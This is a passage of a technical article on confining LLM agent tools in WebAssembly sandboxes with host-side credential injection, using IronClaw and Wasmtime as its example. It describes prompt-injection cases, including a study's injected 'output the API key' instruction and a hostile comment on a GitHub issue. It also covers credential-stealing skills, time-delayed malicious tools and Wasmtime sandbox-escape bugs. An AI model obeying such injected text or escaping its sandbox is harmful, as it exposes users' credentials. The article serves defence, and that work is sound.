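# WebAssembly sandboxes and host-side credential injection for the tools of LLM agents

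## Why agent tools are untrusted, and how the design answers

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions and other software carries them out. The model only produces text, so to read a file, search the web or open a support ticket, the agent runs a tool, which is a program with a defined set of arguments. Many tools need a password or an API key. Often a stranger wrote the tool, or the model generated it a few minutes earlier.

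One way to handle untrusted tools is to run each one in a WebAssembly (Wasm) sandbox. Wasm is a portable bytecode whose programs can access only their own memory and the functions that the surrounding program, called the host, gives them. The host keeps the keys and adds one to an outgoing request after the tool can no longer access that request, so the tool can use the key without holding it.

### Agents, tools and skills

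*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) adopts a definition from the programmer Simon Willison: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The loop works on a growing list of messages, which starts with the agent's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model reads the list and produces a next step. If that step is a tool call, the agent's software extracts the tool's name and arguments, runs the tool and appends its output to the list, and the model then reads the whole list again. This list is the model's context. All the tools share it, so the model sees the output of one tool when it decides how to call the next.

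A skill is a package built around a text file, usually named SKILL.md, that describes in plain language how to reach a goal with the available tools. The model reads this text, which is not itself executed, and chooses the tool calls at run time, so the same skill can lead to different calls on different occasions. Many skills also include scripts, which are tools themselves because they are third-party programs installed with the skill.

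An MCP server is a separate program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for tool calls. It may run on the user's machine or a vendor's.

### Where the credentials sit

Tools usually read their credentials from environment variables, which are named values that a program passes on to the programs it starts, or from plain text files, often one called .env. For example, *GitHub Integration*, a skill for the popular open-source agent OpenClaw, uses shell commands to read a GitHub token from a file in the user's configuration directory, put it into a request header, and send the request to api.github.com with a standard command-line program. Any other script that the agent runs under the same user account can also read that file.

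File permissions do little to protect credentials from an agent's tools. The developer ric03uec documents how the configuration program clawctl sets up an agent named Hermes by writing the GitHub token to a .env file that only the file's owner can read. But the agent and the scripts it starts run as that owner, so they can read the token too. Another agent on the same page, ZeroClaw, removes variables with names like TOKEN or PASSWORD from its shell tool's environment unless the user lists them as exceptions. This is an improvement, but a user who wants GitHub to work from the shell has to list the GitHub token, which makes it available to every shell command.

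Credentials also enter the model's context when a user pastes a key into the chat or a skill's instructions direct the model to pass a key as an argument. MCP can avoid this problem. In GitHub's instructions for its MCP server, the code editor prompts the user for an access token and sends it to the server in a header. The model doesn't need to see the token, although the server still receives it.

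Security researchers have long used the term "ambient authority" for power that code has because of where it runs, without anyone having explicitly granted it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, apply the term to skills, which in many agents inherit every privilege of the process that runs them. For example, a weather skill can read a GitHub token that it doesn't need.

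### A hostile tool and a misled model

Two adversaries matter for the design, and it treats them very differently.

One risk is the tool's own code. It may be malicious, written to steal any data it can reach, or merely faulty, for instance because its author left in a line that prints the token. Either kind of code can leak the credential even if the model makes no mistakes.

The other is a model that someone has misled into misusing a sound tool. Attackers do this through prompt injection, which is text in the data an agent reads that the model follows as an instruction. For example, an attacker writes a sentence into a web page or an e-mail, the agent fetches it during an innocent task, and the model calls a mail tool with the attacker's address as the recipient. Pirch and colleagues treat the model as completely untrusted for this reason. They do not expect injection-proof models in the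 foreseeable future, and they compare the model to the user of an operating system, who may fall for a phishing mail without making the whole system insecure.

A skill contains text as well as code, so a malicious skill can attack the model directly. Chen and colleagues identified 520 leaking skills, 16 of which worked through their text alone.

### How often skills leak credentials

That study is the most detailed measurement of the problem in the skill marketplaces. Chen and colleagues took a snapshot of SkillsMP, a large marketplace of open-source skills, on 12 February 2026 and randomly sampled a tenth of its 170,226 skills, or 17,022. They first searched the sample for keywords such as key prefixes and names of environment variables. They then analysed whether a credential flowed into a network call, a log or a file, and whether the skill's text contained instructions to send or store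 one. This left 3,156 candidates.

The researchers then ran each candidate skill in its own container under Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They planted fake credentials in environment variables, configuration files and arguments, each with a marker so they could recognise it wherever it appeared. They ran every skill three times on its advertised task and three times with an injected instruction hidden in the content it processed, such as a line in a web page telling the agent to output the API key. They found at least one suspicious sign in 1,427 skills. Three of them reviewed these skills by hand and judged that 907 used credentials legitimately. The remaining 520 skills, 3.1% of the sample, included 437 careless ones and 83 malicious ones, with 1,708 separate issues in total.

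| What the careless skills did | Issues | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Printed credentials in logs or other output | 1,007 | 352 |
| Contained credentials written into the code or documentation | 249 | 107 |
| Passed credentials through command lines, process parameters or URLs | 110 | 77 |
| Left credentials in temporary files, caches or shell history | 5 | 5 |

Most of these issues are mundane and come from debug output. Chen and colleagues attribute 73.5% of the 1,371 issues in careless skills to it, which is 59% of all 1,708 issues. On a programmer's own computer, a forgotten print statement writes to a terminal that one person reads. An agent's software captures the same output and adds it to the model's context, where an injected instruction can make the model reveal it. One skill for Google Workspace printed both of the user's OAuth tokens (which a service issues when a user clicks "allow"),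 and Chen and colleagues confirmed the leak with an indirect prompt injection.

The paper reports that 89.6% of affected skills leak during normal execution. But its classification shows that 237 of the 520 skills leaked in at most one of the three ordinary runs and were counted because they leaked under injection. These figures are consistent only if "normal execution" includes reading poisoned content. The 237 skills are more relevant to sandbox design. They show that in nearly half the cases, the skill left a credential where the model could reach it, and an outsider could influence the model through injected content.

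The 3.1% figure is probably too low, because the study began by excluding skills without a credential keyword, and its code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript and did not follow a secret from one variable to another. The figure also comes from a single marketplace.

### Malicious skills for OpenClaw

Deliberate theft is harder to count. OpenClaw users install most of their skills from a public marketplace called ClawHub. On 2 February 2026, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal reported in *From Automation to Infection* that it had analysed more than 3,016 OpenClaw skills. Hundreds had malicious characteristics, and a single publisher accounted for 314 skills, all of them malicious. VirusTotal used a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, to classify the skills and gives no error rate for it, so the count of "hundreds" is uncertain. The cases that its analysts examined by hand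 are much more reliable.

One of them, a skill called "Yahoo Finance", contained almost no code, and no antivirus engine flagged it. Its setup instructions had the user download and run a program. On macOS, that program was a variant of Atomic Stealer, which collects passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes a more direct attack by a weather skill called rankaj. The skill did fetch the weather, but it also read the .env file, where OpenClaw users typically keep their keys for model providers, and sent the contents to a public webhook service together with the weather data. Chen and colleagues describe a skill on SkillsMP that did the same thing.

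Other counts differ widely. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports more than 230 malicious skills for the last days of January and 1 February, while *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly 1,200 for the whole campaign, known as ClawHavoc. On SkillsMP, about one skill in 200 was malicious. On ClawHub, one publisher accounted for about a tenth of the skills VirusTotal had examined, if the 314 skills are among the 3,016. These are different marketplaces, and the ClawHub figure dates from the middle of an attack, so neither figure can be taken as the general rate.

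A tool sandbox can stop a program like Rankaj, because sandboxed code cannot read the .env file or contact the webhook service without a grant for each. Confining the skill's own code would not have stopped "Yahoo Finance", which did its damage through a program that a person ran outside any sandbox. VirusTotal advised keeping credentials out of .env files and having a broker, a separate service that holds the keys, issue short-lived tokens for each task. Credential injection goes further, because the tool does not receive even the short-lived token.

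### IronClaw and the request for issue 42

IronClaw is an open-source agent runtime, written in Rust, that uses this design. Its maker, NEAR AI (2026), announced it on 23 February 2026 as a more secure continuation of the OpenClaw idea, though code was already out by 12 February, when NEAR AI's *ironclaw v0.1.3* (2026) was released. Version 1.0.0 came out on 27 July, and NEAR AI's *ironclaw-v1.0.0* (2026) describes it as a ground-up rebuild with no migration path from the 0.29 line. NEAR AI's *ironclaw-v1.4.0* (2026) followed on 27 August. Wasm tools survived the rebuild, since NEAR AI's *ironclaw-v1.1.1-rc.1* lists a fix to the function these tools use to check that a credential exists.

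The comments at the top of IronClaw's tool interface in version 0.4.0 state the assumption behind the sandbox, which is that Wasm tools are untrusted. They add that these tools have no access by default and never receive secrets.

Suppose, then, that a user asks an agent what issue 42 of the repository acme/site is about. GitHub keeps the repository's code and its numbered issues, which are discussion threads about bugs and plans. The repository is private, so a request to api.github.com must carry a token. The token is a bearer credential, meaning that it works for anyone who holds it, and the user has stored it with the host. The model calls a tool that reads issues and gives it the repository's name and the number 42. With the checks that NEAR AI's *IronClaw*, the project's README, sets out, the request goes through five steps:

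1. **Sandbox:** the tool, which has no network access of its own, composes a GET request for /repos/acme/site/issues/42 at api.github.com and hands it, without a token, to a host function.
2. **Permission grant:** the host looks up the record of what this tool may do and finds that it covers web requests and one named credential, the GitHub token.
3. **Destination check:** the host compares the domain, path and method of the request with the tool's destination allowlist and rejects anything that does not match.
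4. **Credential injection:** the host takes the token from its encrypted store, adds it to the request in memory that the tool cannot read, and sends the request to GitHub.
5. **Leak scans:** the host searches the request for secrets before it adds the token, and searches GitHub's response before the tool gets it back.

All five steps help protect against a hostile or faulty tool. If rankaj's author had written the issue reader, the code would have no .env file to read and no route to a webhook service. If a careless developer had written it, a forgotten print statement could not expose the token, because the tool does not have it. That covers the largest row of the table above, at least for credentials that the host injects. The steps do not protect keys that developers write into their own source code, which are in the package before any host receives it. They also apply only to code that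 runs in the sandbox, and Pirch and colleagues note that IronClaw does not run a tool in Wasm when the agent reaches it through an MCP server.

The same steps protect less against a misled model. If someone adds a comment to issue 42 telling the agent to look up the repository's unpublished security reports, the tool returns the comment with the rest of the thread, and it enters the model's context. The model cannot repeat the token because it has never seen it, which is an improvement over the 237 skills that leaked a credential under injection. But the model can call the issue reader again with other issue numbers. The host will attach the token to each request that falls within the grant, and it cannot tell from the request whether the user or the comment prompted it.

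NEAR AI advertises that "prompt injection and credential exfiltration are mitigated by design, not by policy." A mechanism supports this claim for credential theft, but the five steps only limit the damage from prompt injection in general. To prevent injection, IronClaw relies on other measures, including pattern matching on incoming text and, according to NEAR AI's *Introducing IronClaw 1.0* (2026), explicit user approval for sensitive actions. The remaining possible damage depends on the grant. If the grant only permits reading acme/site, an attacker can make the agent fetch issues from acme/site but still needs another channel, such as a second tool with a wider grant, to get them out.

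## How WebAssembly confines a tool's code

The destination check and the credential injection protect the GitHub token only if the issue reader cannot bypass them. In IronClaw, the tool runs in the same operating-system process as the host, so while the host handles a request, the decrypted token and the code of the running tools share one address space. There is no hardware boundary between them. Their separation depends on how the Wasm runtime compiles each tool's bytecode into machine code.

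IronClaw uses Wasmtime, an open-source runtime from the Bytecode Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions. Microsoft's Wassette, which offers Wasm tools to agents over MCP, also uses Wasmtime, so most of what follows applies to both.

### Validation and compilation

Suppose a developer writes the issue reader in Rust and compiles it to Wasm. The host receives a file of simple instructions, such as "add two 32-bit integers" or "load four bytes from this position in memory".

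The runtime validates this file before it runs any of it. It checks that each instruction gets operands of the right type and that each function, variable or memory the code refers to exists. According to Hex's *Security model*, the documentation of another Wasm runtime, validation proves these properties once, so the interpreter does not have to check them again while the program runs. Validation does not check whether the code is malicious, so a tool that copies every issue it reads into a request to a stranger's server can still pass.

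Wasmtime's default compiler, Cranelift, then translates the bytecode into instructions for the machine's processor. IronClaw does this once, when it registers the tool, and reuses the compiled code for later calls. It also records a hash of the bytecode and does not run a tool whose file no longer matches the hash.

When a tool is registered, IronClaw 0.24.0 briefly starts it to get its description and the format of its arguments. An untrusted tool's code therefore runs before anyone has called the tool, although only inside the sandbox. The description is passed to the model, and the sandbox does not filter its content, so a hostile tool author can put an injected instruction there.

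### An attempt to read outside the memory

A Wasm program keeps its data in a linear memory, a contiguous array of bytes that starts at position 0 and grows in pages, normally of 64 KiB. As Wasmtime's *Security* explains, the compiler turns every pointer in the source code into an offset into this array. The runtime adds the array's real starting address to the offset and never exposes that address to the program.

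Suppose the issue reader's memory has grown to 10 MB, IronClaw's default limit, so its valid offsets run from 0 to 10,485,759. The tool's author wants the GitHub token, guesses that the host keeps it nearby, and has the tool load a byte from offset 20,000,000.

The simplest defence is an explicit bounds check. The compiler puts a comparison before the load, and if the offset is too large, the program stops with an error called a trap. This works on any machine, but it adds work to every memory access.

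On 64-bit machines Wasmtime normally uses a method that takes less computation, described in its documentation page *Struct Config*. The runtime reserves 4 GiB of address space for the memory and makes only the part in use accessible, here the first 10 MB. Reserving addresses does not use physical memory. A 32-bit offset cannot exceed 4 GiB, so every load lands either in the tool's own data or on an inaccessible address. A load from offset 20,000,000 lands on an inaccessible address, so the processor raises a fault and the operating system reports it to Wasmtime, which turns it into a trap.

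However, a load instruction can add a constant of up to almost 4 GiB to the offset. Wasmtime therefore places a guard region, 32 MiB of further inaccessible addresses by default, after the reservation. If the constant is larger than the guard region, the compiler inserts an explicit check. Memories with 64-bit offsets always need explicit checks, because such an offset can reach any address in the process.

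After the trap, IronClaw discards the instance, logs the error and shows the user a cleaned-up message. The tool cannot catch the trap and try the next address. If the model calls the tool again, a new instance starts and hits the same barrier.

Wasmtime also puts a guard region in front of the memory in case a compiler bug makes the machine treat a large offset as a negative number. Correctly compiled code can never touch this region. The documentation lists its size as 2 GB on the security page but 32 MiB in the configuration reference. A 2 GB region would catch every 32-bit offset misread in this way, while 32 MiB would catch only those misread as negative numbers close to zero.

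### Jumps, calls and the way out

Code can escape a sandbox by reading the host's memory or by taking over the flow of execution. In a native program, an attacker can overflow a buffer on the call stack and overwrite a return address, the location where the processor continues when a function ends. Wasmtime keeps return addresses and saved registers outside the linear memory, where no Wasm instruction can read or write them.

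Jumps are restricted too. Within a function, code can branch only to the boundaries of the blocks that enclose it. A direct call identifies its target function by a number that validation has already checked. An indirect call picks its target at run time from a table of functions. The runtime checks that the entry exists and that the function has the expected type, and traps if either check fails. A tool cannot write machine code into its memory and run it, because nothing in its memory is a valid target for a jump.

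Native programs open files and network connections through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Wasm has no instruction for making system calls. A Wasm program instead declares imports, which are functions it expects the host to supply, and the host decides which of them to link. The issue reader's GET request leaves the sandbox as arguments to an imported function. If the host links no functions, the tool can only calculate and return a result.

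WASI, the WebAssembly System Interface, is a standard set of such imports for files, clocks and similar services. IronClaw leaves out WASI's filesystem part and instead provides a narrower function for reading files in the agent's workspace, subject to the permission grant.

### Limits on computing time and memory

None of these rules stops a tool from running an endless loop or allocating all the machine's memory. The host sets limits to prevent this, but IronClaw's documentation and source code give different limits.

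| Default limit for one execution | Documentation | Code of versions 0.22.0 and 0.24.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | 100 million units | 10 million units |
| Memory | 10 MB | 10 MB |
| Elapsed time | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |

IronClaw operators can override these defaults with environment variables and should probably check the values in the installed version before relying on them.

Fuel is a budget of instructions. Wasmtime adds code to the compiled tool that subtracts from the budget as the tool runs and raises a trap when the budget runs out. Almost every Wasm instruction uses one unit, according to a contributor in the Bytecode Alliance's *Stream* (2022), an archive of the project's chat. IronClaw's documentation equates 100 million units with about one second on a typical processor, which looks like a cautious estimate. The tenfold difference between the documentation and the code can matter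 for ordinary tools. A parser that runs ten instructions per byte uses 10 million units on 1 MB of JSON from GitHub.

Epoch interruption measures time instead. A background thread in IronClaw increases the engine's shared counter every 500 milliseconds. At certain points the compiled code compares the counter with a deadline, a check the tool cannot skip, and traps if the deadline has passed.

Fuel is deterministic, so the same program with the same input and fuel stops at the same instruction every time, which makes a failure easy to reproduce. Epochs may interrupt a tool on a busy machine even if it would finish on an idle one, but they are faster. Wasmtime's *Interrupting Wasm Execution* reports a slowdown of around 10% with epochs, and according to the configuration reference, code with epochs has run up to two or three times as fast as code with fuel in some measurements.

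IronClaw uses both fuel and epochs, with epochs as the backup. An endless loop will normally run out of fuel long before the epoch deadline of 30 or 60 seconds, so the backup should rarely be needed.

The issue reader, however, spends most of its time waiting for GitHub. While it waits, no Wasm code is running, so it uses no fuel and reaches no deadline check. According to Wasmtime's documentation, the host is responsible for handling such blocked calls, and one suggested way is to run host functions asynchronously so that a timer can cancel them. IronClaw puts a timer around the whole execution, but the engine settings in version 0.24.0 do not turn on Wasmtime's asynchronous mode, so the timer may only end the agent's wait while the network call continues in the background. A server that never answers could then tie up resources past the stated limit, unless the network code has its own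 timeout.

The limiter in IronClaw 0.22.0 applies its 10 MB limit to each memory separately, checking the new size whenever a memory grows. A comment in the code describes the usage figure as a total across all memories, but the code overwrites the figure each time instead of adding to it. A tool may have up to ten memories, so it could hold about 100 MB. A laptop can spare that much, but a server running many tools at once might not be able to. According to Wasmtime, its limiter also doesn't count the memory the runtime uses for its own bookkeeping.

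### Bugs in the runtime

The protections described so far hold only if the runtime is implemented correctly, as Wasmtime's developers acknowledged about their own runtime in *Security and Correctness in Wasmtime* (2022).

On 9 April 2026, the Bytecode Alliance released fixes for twelve vulnerabilities in Wasmtime, three times as many as in all of 2025. According to *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026), two were sandbox escapes rated Critical, with a severity of 9.0 out of 10.

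One of the two, CVE-2026-34971, was a bug in Cranelift on 64-bit ARM processors. According to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-34971*, the compiled code for some memory accesses computed the same address differently for the bounds check and for the load. A hostile tool could pass the check with a harmless address but load from another, which let it read and write any host memory.

This would defeat all five steps at once for the issue reader. The tool could search the process for the GitHub token and any other credential the host had decrypted. It could also change the host's record of what the tool is allowed to do.

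However, the bug affected only memories with 64-bit offsets. JuliaLang's *Wasmtime* advisory also lists hosts as safe if they leave on Wasmtime's default protections against Spectre, a family of processor attacks. Wasmtime introduced the bug in version 32.0.0 and fixed it in versions 36.0.7, 42.0.2 and 43.0.1.

The other Critical bug, CVE-2026-34987, was in Winch, an alternative compiler that takes less time to generate code. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-34987* describes a working exploit on ARM and a theoretical one on x86-64, the architecture of most PCs and servers. Guard regions did not help because the faulty code could access memory beyond them.

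Neither bug should have affected IronClaw 0.24.0, judging by its engine settings. It leaves the Spectre protections at their default and turns on fuel and epochs, neither of which works with Winch. The less severe advisories are harder to rule out. Four of them, all rated Moderate, concern the component model, the standard for typed interfaces through which IronClaw's tools exchange strings and other values with the host. Their effects include host crashes and a write outside the permitted memory. A release's exposure depends on the Wasmtime version it contains. If Wasmtime is compiled into the agent's program, users cannot update it separately and have to wait for a new release of the agent.

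The Wasmtime team found eleven of the twelve bugs in a three-week search with LLM agents, which read the code and tried to confirm each suspected bug with a working exploit. The team had already tested Wasmtime heavily with random inputs and had formally verified the rules Cranelift uses to choose machine instructions. The ARM bug was in these rules, but the verification missed it because nobody had updated the mathematical model to match the changes in version 32.0.0. Once the team updated it, the verifier flagged the bug.

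The search found nothing new after its second week. That is mildly reassuring about this method, but attackers can also use LLM agents with better models.

The most widely used configuration, Cranelift on x86-64, was not affected by either Critical bug, but it has had less severe ones. An earlier advisory, listed by NixOS as *Wasmtime segfault or unused out-of-sandbox load with f64.copysign operator on x86-64*, describes compiled code that could load data from outside the sandbox if the host had turned guard pages off. The tool could not see the loaded data without a further bug in Cranelift. With guard pages on, the same mistake causes a fault instead of a stray read.

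### Memory corruption inside the sandbox

The runtime checks that a tool's code stays within the tool's memory, but it doesn't check the bounds of individual objects inside that memory. Suppose the issue reader is written in C and copies each comment into a 1,000-byte buffer without checking the length. A longer comment will overwrite whatever comes next in memory, perhaps the repository name for the next request.

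Whoever wrote the comment then controls part of the tool without having to mislead the model. They cannot overwrite a return address, but they may be able to change the number that selects a function for an indirect call, making the tool run a different function of the same type.

Such an attack stays within the tool's permission grant, which is why Wasmtime's *What is considered a security vulnerability?* does not count errors that remain inside the sandbox as vulnerabilities. The same page warns developers of host programs never to trust values from a tool blindly, even when they wrote the tool themselves. A sound tool can become hostile during a call by reading a comment that carries such an attack. Rust and other memory-safe languages prevent most such overflows in the tool's source code, but the host's developers cannot assume that a stranger wrote the tool carefully in one of them.

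The text a tool prints can also do damage outside the sandbox. Some terminals respond to special character sequences by writing files or running commands, so Wasmtime neutralises these sequences when a tool prints directly to a terminal.

### Timing and the fresh instance

A program can leak information through the time it takes, even if its output is harmless. Processors keep recently used data in a cache, a small and fast memory. One program can sometimes time its own reads to work out which data another program used shortly before. Security researchers call this a timing side channel.

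IronClaw starts a fresh instance, with new memory and new variables, for every execution. If the issue reader handles a confidential thread in one call, the text is no longer there in the next, so a hostile tool cannot build up a collection of everything it has seen. But starting a new instance does not reset the processor's cache or the records it keeps to predict branches, because these are not part of the instance. The documentation therefore goes too far when it claims that fresh instances "eliminate timing side channels from previous executions."

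By default on Linux, Wasmtime instances of the same tool share one physical copy of the tool's initial data in memory until one of them writes to it. A later call could in principle time a read from that data and learn whether an earlier call had used it.

The weaker guarantee, that no data carries over, also depends on the runtime. Wasmtime has an optional mode that pools memory and reuses it between instances. ETECS's *CVE-2026-34988* reproduces one of the April advisories, about a bug in this mode that could pass the contents of one instance's memory to the next. The bug required several unusual settings at once, including a guard region of size zero, and JuliaLang's *JLSEC-2026-1362* confirms that the default settings were safe. IronClaw 0.24.0 does not turn on the pooling mode.

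Spectre attacks combine timing with speculative execution. When a processor reaches a branch, it predicts the outcome and continues before the actual outcome is available. If the branch is a bounds check, the processor may briefly execute a load that the check will block. It discards the result, but the load leaves a trace in the cache that the program can detect by timing memory accesses.

Wasmtime's usual memory layout helps against this version of the attack because there is no bounds check for the processor to mispredict, and a 32-bit offset still lands on empty addresses. Where explicit checks are necessary, Cranelift adds instructions that block the forbidden load. Wasmtime also protects function-table lookups and multi-way branches, but its documentation describes these protections as basic mitigation and the subject as ongoing research.

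The practical risk to IronClaw is probably small, for reasons other than the fresh instance. Cache timing needs a clock with nanosecond resolution. Tools can read the time without permission, but the documented function returns a Unix timestamp, which normally counts whole seconds. A common substitute for a fine clock is a second thread that counts continuously, but IronClaw disables Wasm threads. An attacker could still repeat a measurement until the differences add up, but the fuel limit restricts the number of repetitions. This assumes the host does not link a finer clock through WASI.

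Microsoft describes Wassette's isolation as "on par with modern browser engines." This is a fair description of the Wasm sandbox, but browsers such as Chrome also put different websites into separate processes, largely because of Spectre. A host that runs all its tools in one process lacks this second barrier.

### Containers, gVisor and microVMs

The main alternatives run the tool as an ordinary Linux program and put the boundary around it. In a container, the kernel restricts which files, processes and networks the program can access. gVisor, from Google, adds a substitute kernel that runs as a normal program and handles most of the tool's system calls. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, and the processor's virtualisation features isolate it from the rest of the host.

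| Boundary | What a tool has to break | What starts with each new sandbox | What it can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasm in the host's process | Wasmtime or a host function | A memory and an instance | Programs compiled to Wasm |
| Container | The shared kernel | A process | Linux programs |
| gVisor | gVisor, then the shared kernel | A process and gVisor's kernel | Most Linux programs |
| MicroVM | The virtual machine software | A guest kernel and a process | Linux programs |

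The usual argument for Wasm is that containers share the host's kernel. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026), a design for financial agents, rejects containers for this reason, because a kernel exploit in generated code can take over the machine. Rashie is right about the kernel. A tool in a container can make many different system calls with arguments it chooses, and a bug in any of them may let it escape. A Wasm tool can't make system calls itself and reaches the kernel only through what the host does for it. But Rashie also calls Wasm's sandbox mathematically secure, which the ARM bug in Cranelift disproves.

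The comparison also depends on what a tool can reach once it escapes. A Wasm tool has far fewer functions to attack than a tool in a container, but if it escapes in IronClaw, it is already in the process that decrypts the credentials. A tool in a container would still have to get through the kernel to reach them, because the host would keep them in a separate process. A microVM puts a separate kernel and a separate address space between the tool and the credentials, which makes it the stronger choice for code that is likely to be hostile.

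A Wasm sandbox starts faster and uses less memory than a microVM, because Wasmtime creates a new instance by setting up a small memory inside a process that is already running, whereas a microVM has to boot a kernel. Compilation is the slow part for Wasm, and IronClaw's developers estimate in their code that storing the compiled result on disk makes later starts 10 to 50 times faster. A single user's agent may wait several seconds for the model to choose its next step, so a sandbox that starts a fraction of a second faster changes little. The savings in time and memory add up for a service that runs thousands of short tool calls for many users.

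The alternatives to Wasm have better language support. Microsoft provides examples of Wassette tools in Python, JavaScript, Rust and Go, so developers have a reasonable choice for new tools. But a Python tool has to include a Python interpreter, which may not fit within a 10 MB limit. Existing tools are the larger problem. The shell-based *GitHub Integration* skill can run in a container almost unchanged, but someone has to rewrite it to run in a Wasm sandbox without shell access.

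## Granting permissions from zero

A Wasm program with no imported functions can neither steal the GitHub token nor read issue 42. The host has to let the issue reader send GET requests to api.github.com and use one credential. Ideally, the host allows nothing else, to minimize the damage a hostile version of the tool could do.

IronClaw calls the entries in a tool's permission grant "capabilities". Computer scientists have used this word since the 1960s for a stricter idea, and the difference determines how much the host must check correctly.

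### Ambient authority and capabilities

In *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966), Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described a computer on which many programs share memory and devices. For each computation, the system keeps a list of what they called capabilities. Each capability points to one object, such as a block of memory, and specifies what the computation may do with it. A program refers to an object by its position in the list and can't edit the list directly, so it can't reach an object that isn't listed.

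Most operating systems work differently. Mark Miller's dissertation *Robust Composition* (2006) illustrates this with two Unix commands that both copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the shell passes two names to the program cp, which opens the files itself. It can do so only because it has ambient authority, here the user's right to open any of their files, and a malicious cp could overwrite all of them. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files and passes the open files to cat. An open file both identifies the file and gives the right to use it, so cat could do this job without any further authority. (On an ordinary Unix system it still has the user's other rights, so the second command isn't actually safer.)

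Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists several design principles. Under least privilege, a program gets only the rights its job requires. Under fail-safe defaults, it has no access until someone grants it. Under complete mediation, the system checks every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder also warn against remembering the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since.

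### Files and interfaces in WASI

WASI applies the capability idea to files. Suppose a user wants a tool to read one folder of notes. The host opens the folder before the tool starts and gives the tool a handle to this "preopened directory". To open a file, the tool must supply a handle and a path relative to it, and the runtime rejects any path that leads out of the folder. No WASI function opens a file by its absolute path alone, so a tool without a preopened directory cannot open any files.

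In the component model, a handle is a number that the runtime looks up in a table it keeps for each component. A tool that tries other numbers can reach only the handles in its own table. This table is very close to Dennis and Van Horn's capability list.

Developers describe a component's functions in a WebAssembly Interface Types (WIT) file. The file groups functions into interfaces, and a "world" lists the interfaces a component imports and exports, so a host can inspect the imports before running any of the component's code. For example, a component that imports no network function cannot call one.

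### The six functions of IronClaw's interface

The file tool.wit in version 0.4.0 of IronClaw defines a single world for all tools. Each tool exports three functions, which execute a request, return the format of the arguments and return a description for the model. The host provides six functions to each tool.

| Host function | Purpose | Result without a grant |
|---|---|---|
| log | Write a log message | Works |
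| now-millis | Read the time | Works |
| workspace-read | Read a file in the agent's workspace | Empty, as for a missing file |
| http-request | Send a web request | Error message |
| tool-invoke | Call another tool | Error message |
| secret-exists | Check whether a named credential is stored | False |

workspace-read accepts only relative paths without "..", and there is no function for writing files. Because a forbidden file and a missing one produce the same result, a tool cannot find out which files exist outside its grant. The drawback is that a developer who forgot to request a folder gets no hint about what went wrong.

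http-request takes a method, a URL, headers and optionally a body and a timeout. It returns the server's status code, headers and body. The timeout is 30 seconds by default, and the host caps it at the limit for the whole call. This should prevent a silent server from holding a connection open indefinitely, which the timer around the tool's execution may not do on its own.

secret-exists lets the issue reader tell the user that the GitHub token is missing before it sends a request that GitHub would refuse. The tool learns whether the token exists but not its value.

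These functions take ordinary strings. Anyone can write a URL, so having one does not give a tool the right to contact that destination, and the host has to check the URL against the tool's grant on every call. IronClaw's "capabilities" are therefore entries in a permission list, not capabilities in Dennis and Van Horn's sense. If an attacker has tampered with a text-parsing library inside the issue reader, that library can make any http-request call the tool's grant permits. With handles, the tool's developer could withhold the network handle from the parser, at least in a language that prevents the parser from searching the tool's memory for it.

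### A check in the host or a missing import

IronClaw 0.24.0 still uses one world for all tools. During a run, the host keeps each tool's grant in host memory, which the tool can't access. A calculator that needs no permissions can still import http-request. If it calls the function, the host looks up the grant, finds no web access and, according to third-party documentation for IronClaw, returns an error instead of stopping the tool. grain, another agent runtime built on Wasmtime, does the same for its plugins.

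Suppose IronClaw's developers add a faster way to send requests and forget to include the permission check. Every installed tool, including the calculator, could then use the network. If the host instead linked http-request only for tools with some web access, the calculator couldn't reach the faulty code, and only tools that already had some web access could exploit the bug.

However, the missing import can't replace the check. The issue reader needs http-request, and importing it doesn't specify which repository the tool may read. For this tool, a forgotten check is equally harmful in both designs.

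Linking functions per tool also makes the host less flexible. A component that imports an unavailable function doesn't start, whereas a tool that receives an error can continue without the web. A host can avoid this by linking a stub that always returns an error. The stub contains no network code, so a bug in the real function can't affect the calculator. IronClaw starts a new instance for each execution, so it could choose between the stub and the real function each time with little overhead. The remaining danger would be linking the wrong one, but the code that makes this choice is much easier to review than the code that sends requests.

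Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembered checks also applies to IronClaw 0.24.0, which reads a tool's permission file when it loads the tool. If the user deletes a permission from the file, the running agent probably keeps it until it reloads the tool.

### What a tool can do without any grant

The calculator can write up to 1,000 log entries of 4 KB each per execution, or about 4 MB of text. Its author can't read this log directly, but the text leaves the sandbox, so the log is a possible channel for leaks.

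Even access to the clock is a risk, because a malicious tool can use it to behave well until a certain date. A reviewer who tests the tool before then won't see the malicious behavior.

The clock in the interface file counts milliseconds, which is finer than whole seconds but still too coarse for cache timing. Tools may also have access to a finer clock. IronClaw 0.24.0 creates a WASI context for each run, with no files or environment variables. IronClaw's developer guide, *Tool System*, tells developers to compile Rust tools for a target whose standard library normally imports WASI functions. If IronClaw links Wasmtime's standard implementation of these functions, tools also get random numbers and a clock that counts nanoseconds. Such a clock would remove one of the main obstacles to the timing attacks described earlier.

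Permissions limit what a tool's code can do, but they don't control the data passed to it in arguments or the output the model reads. If the user pastes a key into the chat and the model copies it into a calculator's arguments, the calculator has the key even if it was granted no permissions. The calculator can also return an injected instruction instead of a sum.

### The grant for the issue reader

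IronClaw reads a tool's permissions from a manifest, a file that lists what the tool needs. The manifest for github.wasm, for example, is github.capabilities.json in the same folder. A tool without a manifest gets no permissions, which follows the principle of fail-safe defaults.

The issue reader's manifest could look like this:

```json
{
  "description": "Reads issues in acme/site",
  "http": {
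    "allowlist": [
      {
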